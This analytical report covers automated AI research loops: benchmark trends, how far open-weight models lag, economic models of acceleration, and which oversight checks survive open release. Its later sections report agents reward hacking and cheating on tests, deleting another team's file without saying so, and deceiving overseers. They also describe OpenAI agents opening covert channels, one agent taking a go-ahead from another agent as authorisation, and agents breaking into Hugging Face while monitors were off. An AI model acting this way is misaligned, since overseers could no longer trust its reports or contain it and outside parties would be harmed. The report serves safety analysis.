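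In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, raised GLM-5.2's score under the standard limits as well. Its harness first searches a library of over 300 papers for suitable training methods, then changes one component at a time so that the agent can tell which change helped. DeepLearning.AI's news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* had already put GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

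| Agent | Weights | Score under standard limits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Open | 13.9% | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 23.2% | Rank and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 29.5% | Gao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 34.3% | *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 34.1% | *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.2% | *TrainExplorer* |
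| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer harness | Open | 39.0% | *TrainExplorer* |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.8% | Clark |
| Claude Opus 5 in the Locus harness | Closed | 44.7% | Clark |

Differences of a few points mean little here. Gao and colleagues used a weaker GPU than the official one, which may partly explain their lower figure for GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 scored 30.7% in the DeepLearning.AI comparison, 11 points below Clark's figure. Still, open-weight agents that barely improved on untrained models in March were competing with good closed ones by the summer.

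### How far open-weight models lag

To measure lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model released on date D and find the earliest date T on which any closed model scored at least as well. The lag is D − T, and it varies with the abilities they test.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in general ability by an average of four months, based on models released since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

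The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges the model, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. On a software test that CAISI had never published, so that no developer could have trained on the answers, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The gap was smaller on a well-known public coding test, where they scored 75% and 87%. This fits a complaint in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

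Open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber skills by a similar range. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI's comparison implies about four months for GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3, in October, so it is hard to say that the gap is still closing.

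None of these figures measures AI research itself, but PostTrainBench gives a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag in one part of it. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, about three months after Gemini 3 Pro, the earliest closed model in the March results that scored at least as well. Even on the lowest of its reported scores, GLM-5.2 beat the results that Gao and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April, so its lag behind the closed models tested was under two months. Open-weight models may lag further in parts of research that the benchmark leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth studying.

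### Why abilities grow after release

A test at release measures a model with the harnesses and training methods available at the time. The weights stay available while those methods improve, so the same model can become more capable for years after its release.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is an example. According to its model card, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and every gain came from post-training. Van Weelie (2026) reports in *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* that the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 4.6% to 28.3% in Z.ai's own evaluation. According to the card, scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, and cyber skills grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Outside testers examining GLM-5.2 in June could hardly have predicted such fast growth when its developer did not.

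An outside group could in principle have trained GLM-5.2 the same way, but it would have needed Z.ai's data, skill and computing power. Gao and colleagues, a smaller team, built 281 practice tasks in model training from published research and recorded frontier models attempting them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and improved its model. They used those sessions to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters.

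Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% under the same conditions. The model completed at least one successful training run in 15 of the 28 combinations before the extra training and in all 28 afterwards. On a shorter version of the benchmark, it scored 53% after training on sessions that had passed both checks, but 31% or less when Gao and colleagues applied only one.

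The result has limits. The practice tasks closely resemble the benchmark, and the model did worse on difficult mathematics and creative writing. It also learned from stronger models, so a group with no access to such models could not have repeated the work from scratch. Gao and colleagues point out that their model improved smaller models rather than training its own successor.

A better harness can raise a model's performance without changing its weights. GLM-5.2 scored about seven points higher with TrainExplorer than with Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and Locus added more than ten points to Claude Opus 5's score. Closed models benefit from new methods too, so these gains do not necessarily shorten the lag. But they matter if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, because a model that was safely below that level at release may later reach it. A developer deciding whether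 to publish would have to leave a margin for later gains, probably a large one, judging by GLM-5.3.

### Who can run which loop

Nobody has to register a research loop, so any count of the people able to run one is rough. The estimates below give only the order of magnitude.

The 12,439 copies of autoresearch on GitHub are the best clue to the number of hobbyists. Many people who copied it probably never ran it, while others will have downloaded it without copying it on GitHub, so it seems plausible that there are thousands or tens of thousands of hobbyists. With a rented GPU, they can tune small models or attempt single PostTrainBench tasks for about $35 each.

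Academic groups can design new harnesses and retrain mid-sized open-weight models. Gao and colleagues cite more than a dozen 2026 projects on agents that improve models or harnesses. There are probably dozens of groups active in this area and several hundred with the skill to join them. Academic and company research overlap, since ByteDance employees worked on RSI-Dojo and Alibaba employees worked on TrainExplorer.

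A funded start-up such as Intology can use thousands of GPU-hours on one experiment. Perhaps a few dozen start-ups have the money and interest to do this. They can build the best harnesses, but they usually start from someone else's base model.

Open-weight developers can train their own base models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai do so in China, while Google and OpenAI have published some smaller models alongside their closed ones. Newer entrants, such as the American company Thinking Machines, bring the total to around ten. Not all of these developers are rich by industry standards. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although CAISI reports that investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026. Interconnects predicts that some of the Chinese developers will run short of funding, which could reduce their number.

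Almost any state could pay for a loop on the scale of Locus, but most lack the staff. Perhaps 20 could assemble a competent team, and the United States and China are the most likely to be able to match a frontier developer. A state could also take over a company's work, and it has less to fear from regulators than anyone else.

| Actor | Loop within reach | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Tuning small models on one GPU | Thousands to tens of thousands |
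| Academic groups | New harnesses, further training of mid-sized models | Dozens active, hundreds able |
| Funded start-ups | Thousands of GPU-hours on one project | A few dozen |
| Open-weight developers | Training new base models and improving them | About ten |
| States | From start-up scale to frontier scale | About 20, of which perhaps two at the frontier |

The premise that many actors can run research loops therefore holds for small loops. It is much weaker for loops that could produce a new frontier-scale model, which only about ten open-weight developers and a few states might be able to run.

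However, the boundaries between these levels can shift quickly. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GLM-5.2, which CAISI had run on data-centre GPUs, scored 29.5% on PostTrainBench. Their own retrained model scored 30.0% and would fit on a single H100 at one byte per parameter.

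## Whether a small actor's loop could accelerate

A research loop accelerates if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Neither Karpathy's loop nor RSI-Dojo accelerated, because no agent in either went on to improve itself. Economists have a simple model of when research speeds up or slows down, and several groups have applied it to AI.

### How better AI speeds up research

In the model, better AI adds research labour, because it can do more of the work and because more efficient software lets the same chips run more agents. The extra labour then produces better AI. But ideas also get harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and this works against the feedback.

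Chan and colleagues set out a version in which AI does all the research. A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. With AI doing all the research, E rises in proportion to A. (This is exact if better software means cheaper agents, but only a guess if it means cleverer ones.) The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β.

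The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so doubling research effort eventually multiplies software quality by 2^r. The table uses Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01 and an assumed initial doubling time for software quality of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace.

| r | Second doubling takes | Ninth doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.6 months | 24 months | Progress fades |
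| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Progress continues at the same rate |
| 1.39 | 3.4 months | About two weeks | Progress accelerates |

The last row is Chan and colleagues' own central case. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI has already taken over all the research, that r stays the same and that nothing else holds progress back. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software will run into physical limits, but nobody knows how far away they are.

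### How reliable the estimates of r are

Chan and colleagues took their values from Ho and Whitfill, whose article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) compares growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency. The central estimates for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) extend well below 1, so on this evidence progress in those fields could either accelerate or fade.

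Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from elsewhere. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Counting the wider effort would probably raise r. But computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent progress in software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. The averages also imply a λ of 1.40, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts.

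They also tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

A more serious difficulty is that research needs chips as well as researchers. When AI takes over the research, labour can multiply quickly while the supply of chips stays much the same. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input. In a standard formula that lets labour partly make up for scarce computing, only the remaining third of the input grows with A. This cuts the effective r to a third of its value, so the central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 and progress fades even for the largest developers.

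### An actor with a thousandth of the computing power

r describes a field of research, so it should be much the same for large and small actors. The main difference is how fast their loops run at the start.

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier developer has the equivalent of a million H100s. An actor with a thousandth of that has 1,000, which would cost about $22 million to $26 million a year to rent at the prices Rank and colleagues give. A well-funded start-up could afford this. Locus's longer benchmark run, at just over 4,000 H100-hours, would take about four hours on these chips. A hobbyist with one GPU has a thousandth of the start-up's compute.

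Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. If models matched expert researchers and needed as much compute to run as today's models, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The small actor would have the equivalent of about 20,000. It also needs chips for experiments, so suppose it uses half its chips for those and the other half to run 10,000 agents.

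**If useful experiments can stay small**, the actor is in a strong position. Its other 500 chips could run 144,000 of Karpathy's five-minute experiments a day, or about 14 for each of its 10,000 agents. Chan and colleagues put the research staff of frontier companies in the thousands, so 10,000 expert agents would outnumber their current staff. The small actor might then start at roughly today's pace, and if r were 1.39, its progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. That starting pace is generous, because today's progress comes from the whole field, which uses far more computing power.

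The actor's training runs would still be much smaller, but better software could make up for this. Closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings of efficiency, or around 18 months on the same assumptions. The actor could then use its own chips to train a model that matched what the frontier developer can train today. A thousandfold gain, or three orders of magnitude, may be possible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research group Forethought, assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation.

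But the frontier developer would also be accelerating, with 1,000 times as many agents. Even if λ were only 0.5, so that doubling the workforce raised the pace by about 40%, the developer's research would initially move about 32 times as fast as the small actor's.

**If experiments must grow with frontier training runs**, the small actor's agents have almost nothing to do. Testing one idea at the scale of Kimi K2.5's training run would take the small actor's 500 experimental chips more than four months at their theoretical top speed. The frontier developer could do the same computation in about three hours. Frontier training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year. After two more years of growth at that rate, a proportionally larger test would take the small actor six to nine years.

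Adding agents would not help much. Tom Davidson works through one formula for this kind of bottleneck in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* In that formula, a developer that added unlimited AI labour today without adding chips would make software progress only about 30 times faster. By the same formula, an actor with a thousandth of the chips could reach at most about 3% of the developer's present pace, even with unlimited AI labour, and its first doubling would take more than 12 years instead of 4.5 months.

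Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the algorithms used for initial training became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at frontier scale. Many of the best discoveries seem to help mainly people with a lot of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that this may be partly because researchers had more and more computing power and looked for methods that would use it.

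A small actor can get around some of this by starting from a downloaded model and improving it through post-training, which needs far less computing power. Z.ai's gains from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 show that one round of post-training can achieve a lot. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training as a way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go.

A small actor's loop could accelerate only if fairly small experiments were enough, and in that case a frontier developer's loop could accelerate faster. The small actor could still do harm despite being slower, particularly if the frontier developers had chosen to hold back.

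### Why the data do not settle the question

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how easily research labour can replace computing. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of staff and chips changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

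The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can replace computing. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage increasingly holds research back. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and at −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

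Both results come from the same history. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wages, and companies bought far more computing per employee, as one would expect if they could substitute computing for researchers. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that they needed these experiments.

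The two results imply different conditions for software progress to accelerate by itself. With an elasticity above 1, acceleration depends on r. With an elasticity below 1, it requires discoveries to get easier as they accumulate. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about overcoming the bottleneck, because better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But this may not help if experiments have to keep pace with frontier models. The same algorithms make the largest training runs more efficient, so developers can build more capable models, which take larger experiments to improve.

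Whitfill and Wu's data are limited. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value doesn't matter, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong. The first result is also somewhat uncertain, because pricing chips differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

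Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and measuring how much they discover. Testing whether small-scale discoveries still work at the frontier would require a frontier-scale training run, which few organisations can afford. CSET warns that even good new data may not end the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

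### Losses and delays in the loop

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that AI is already improving AI but argues that friction will use up much of the gain in each round. He argues that agents do well when they have one number to improve, as in Karpathy's loop, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many goals. He estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training. He also remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about automated model design, which never changed his job.

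Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem, because copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas and few people could think of 300 tasks a day to give them. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of parallel work. If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and the other 10% took as long as before, research as a whole would become only ten times faster. He also sees friction in the competition inside large companies for money and chips.

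A small actor would largely escape the office politics and would have fewer agents to coordinate. But it would suffer more from the narrow range of research that can be automated, because it has fewer experienced people to notice when a model has become worse despite a better score. Since Lambert wrote, scores on PostTrainBench have risen quickly, as he expected, but this does not show that agents can build a good general-purpose model. However, the faster progress at Anthropic fits his forecast of a roughly linear trend less well.

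Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyses acceleration in terms of generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and the AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so in this model speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If generation time has a minimum, say one week, this never happens, however much each round adds.

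Ord thinks generation time likely has a minimum. If so, progress might accelerate while generation time falls, continue for a while at a high but steady growth rate, and then level off. A measured value of r above 1 today is therefore some evidence for acceleration, but it does not show how long the acceleration would last.

Generation time is a particular problem for a small actor. In Ord's examples, a loop takes decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better method of initial training, and seconds for changes to the harness. Someone with 1,000 chips can run the fast loops many times but can hardly run the slow ones. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own harness may find some improvements,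 but it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short spurt of growth. Suppose training consists of two steps that cost the same, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they made that step free, training would be only twice as efficient. Similarly, if chips already run at half their theoretical speed, better code can at most double that speed.

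### Evidence from the best-equipped developers

Acceleration should appear first at frontier developers, which have the most agents and chips. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

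Progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or chips, each extra point on an index combining many AI benchmarks must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's staff came to report that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is too high. But they assume that r is 1 when calculating the threshold. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

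Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports the company's finding that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

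Kavukcuoglu was using the term in its looser sense, and AI can help a great deal with research without speeding up progress. If each new advance is harder to find, a company may need that help just to keep its usual pace. This would reconcile the two statements, though the company may also have seen something change between October and November.

Agents have had less success with whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which recent frontier AI systems had to invent a training method as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covered only one paper, and AI systems are improving quickly, but the result suggests that the full automation assumed in the model had not arrived by October 2026.

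### Which actors could start a runaway process

A runaway process needs agents that can do the whole research job, an effective r above 1, and enough chips for the experiments that matter. Only the chips depend much on who the actor is, at least once open-weight models are good enough.

| Actor | If small experiments are enough | If experiments must grow with frontier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Narrow gains on small models | Narrow gains on small models |
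| Academic groups | New methods that larger actors could scale up | Better harnesses and post-training |
| Start-ups with about 1,000 data-centre chips | A runaway is possible, from a slow start | Modest gains that soon run out |
| Open-weight developers | A runaway is possible, from a faster start | Steady progress, limited by chips |
| Frontier developers and perhaps two states | The likeliest to start a runaway | Faster progress, but a runaway would need many more chips |

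On present evidence, frontier developers and the two leading states could plausibly start a runaway process, and the open-weight developers are the next most likely to do so. Start-ups could plausibly start one only under the more favourable assumption about experiments. Hobbyists and most academic groups could make a modest or narrow improvement at most.

An actor can also move up the table by using revenue from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop can sustain acceleration even when software alone cannot. This loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build. A start-up that grew this way would also become easier for a government to notice.

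A badly supervised agent can do damage without improving itself. Progress can also be dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of advances each year. Among the actors in the table, only the largest look capable of such a speed-up soon.

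## What goes wrong when a loop runs without oversight

Even a research loop that never accelerates can produce a harmful model or let its agents damage other people's computers. Frontier developers have several ways to catch such problems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after a safety review, according to the Chinese news report *Agent“越狱”的120小时，与一份“粗制滥造”的真相* (Huxiu, 2026). Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

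The check worked because OpenAI tested the model while it still controlled every copy. If the weights had already been public, OpenAI could have used the same results to warn people about the model, but it could not have taken back the copies they had downloaded.

### Checks inside and outside a laboratory

Most of the checks a frontier developer can apply to automated research depend on one organisation controlling the model, the machines and the people who use them.

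| Check | What a frontier developer can do | Once strangers run the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | Watch what agents do and stop a run | Survives only if the user sets it up |
| Isolated environments | Keep agents away from the internet and other systems | Survives only if the user builds one |
| Tests before deployment | Hold back a model that fails | Tests before publication still help, but miss later changes |
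| Power to withdraw a model | Restore an older version or end access | Lost |
| Outside review | Show independent experts the logs | Anyone can study the weights, but not a private loop |
| Incident reporting | Tell victims, officials and the public | Depends on the user noticing and owning up |

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use two OpenAI models to show how a developer loses the power to withdraw a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

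A careful user can rebuild some of the other checks. Someone running a small loop like Karpathy's with an open-weight agent could isolate the computer fairly well by disconnecting it from the internet. Monitoring takes more effort, because a person or another model has to follow what the agents are doing and react in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's current rule for its most severe automated alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A hobbyist who leaves a loop running overnight would not see the alert until morning, though laboratories' own monitoring also has gaps.

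Tests before publication are the last check that covers every user, but some developers do little testing. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, reported in August 2026 that developers often release open models without safety testing comparable to that of closed models. Further training can also make test results out of date, as the jump in cyber skills from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

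Outside review is the one area where publication clearly helps. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. But to review what a model's agents did in a particular loop, researchers need records that only the owner has.

Incident reports have the same problem. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of deceptive behaviour by its models in September, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers and wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If a private user's agent misbehaves, outsiders will learn of it only if the user tells them or a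 victim traces the damage.

Training gives published models some safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but these are not very durable. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. Thousands of modified text models without their original safeguards are already in circulation.

The effects of leaving dangerous material out of the training data seem to last longer, at least for whole fields of science. Some developers have used this method to greatly reduce what their models know about biological weapons, though one attempt with gpt-oss made little difference. The method seems unlikely to work for AI research, because a model that knew nothing about improving training code would also be bad at programming.

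### A loop that improves the wrong thing

A loop needs a score, and the score is never quite the same as what its owner wants. The failure develops in steps:

1. The owner wants a better model and gives the agent a number to raise.
2. The agent tries many changes, and the loop keeps those that raise the number.
3. Some of these changes improve the model. Others exploit a weakness in how the number is calculated.
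4. The loop keeps both, because it has no other way to judge them, and the next round starts from there.
5. The score keeps rising after the model has stopped improving, or while it gets worse in ways that the score leaves out.

This can happen without any cheating. Write the measured gain from a change as

S = Q + E,

where Q is the real gain and E is the error in measuring it. Suppose Q and E are independent and both follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent tries 100 changes and keeps the one with the highest score, the measured gain averages about 3.5 but the real gain only about 1.8. Half of the apparent progress is error, for the same reason that the most optimistic of 100 actors usually overestimates a step. An owner who tests the winning change again on fresh data will notice the shortfall.

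An agent that deliberately looks for weaknesses in the score makes this worse, because it is searching for changes with a large E. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often it happens. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

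| Models | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models came from developers including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. None of these models came close to the best closed models, but two closed models did worse than all four. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights. The estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2%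 to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

A loop gives an agent many chances to cheat. If an agent ran 100 experiments a night and had a 0.8% chance of cheating in each, it would cheat at least once on 55% of nights. At 16.6%, the lowest rate among the open-weight models, it would cheat in about 17 experiments a night. Real experiments may offer fewer loopholes than Gray Swan's scenarios, but an owner who looks only at the final score could not tell which of the night's improvements were real.

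Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models appeared to solve 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating moved to places where it was harder to see.

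Measured cheating rates also depend on who is monitoring. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which five closed models each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs. AISI calls such figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. A private user who relies on a simpler monitor would presumably miss more.

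### A flaw that passes to the next model

When one model helps build the next, a bad habit can outlast the experiment where it began. Suppose an agent discovers that it can score well by finding hidden answers, and the loop records the session as a success. The owner then trains a new model on successful sessions, or rewards it for similar results, and the new model picks up the habit along with the useful skills. Later, that model runs experiments, writes tests and judges results for its own successor, and it may accept a method that it uses itself.

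OpenAI found signs of the first part of this sequence while training one of its internal research models. The agents increasingly tried to find hidden files and test the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks this may have made the finished model more likely to try similar things in later tests. The company noticed the trend only when it reviewed its records after a serious incident.

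InternetUA and Faisal both report Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that flaws in a trained model may be impossible to detect and are expensive to fix, because the developer has to retrain it. They also think human review is weakening inside laboratories, mainly because AI produces so much code. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They want independent auditors to question researchers about their work, without AI assistance, and to halt work that nobody can explain. Somebody running a loop alone at home has no auditor and probably no second reviewer.

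A made-up example shows how much review could matter. Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw. If reviewers catch nine flaws out of ten, the chance that at least one gets through in ten generations is about 5%, compared with 40% without review.

Many flaws limit the harm they can do because they make a model worse at research, which slows the loop down. For example, if Gao and colleagues had skipped one of their two quality checks on practice sessions, they would have produced a weaker agent. The more dangerous flaws leave research skill intact. If a model is willing to deceive people or ignore limits but still gets good experimental results, a score based on those results won't remove the flaw and might even favour it.

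### Agents that leave their assigned environment

Agents can also act outside the systems their owner meant them to work in. This often begins when an agent cannot finish a task with the tools it has and looks for another way. It finds something its owner left accessible, such as a shared service or somebody's password, and uses it to gain more access. It may end up attacking strangers' computers while still trying to finish the original task.

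The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in much this way. The company was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, without the full safeguards it applies to public products. Of these exercises, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the exercises they discussed were among those 198.

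METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them later joined the attack. METR, whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their methods. The effort did not improve their scores.

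Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. Another hesitated because it had no permission to touch a real company's systems. When a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, but the staff who repaired it did not know what the messages meant. The repairs incidentally wiped the messages, and within days the agents had built a new channel. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th. OpenAI's own security alert came on the 19th. The company had monitors for agents' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It later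 calculated that its late-August monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the system's detection of this kind of behaviour.

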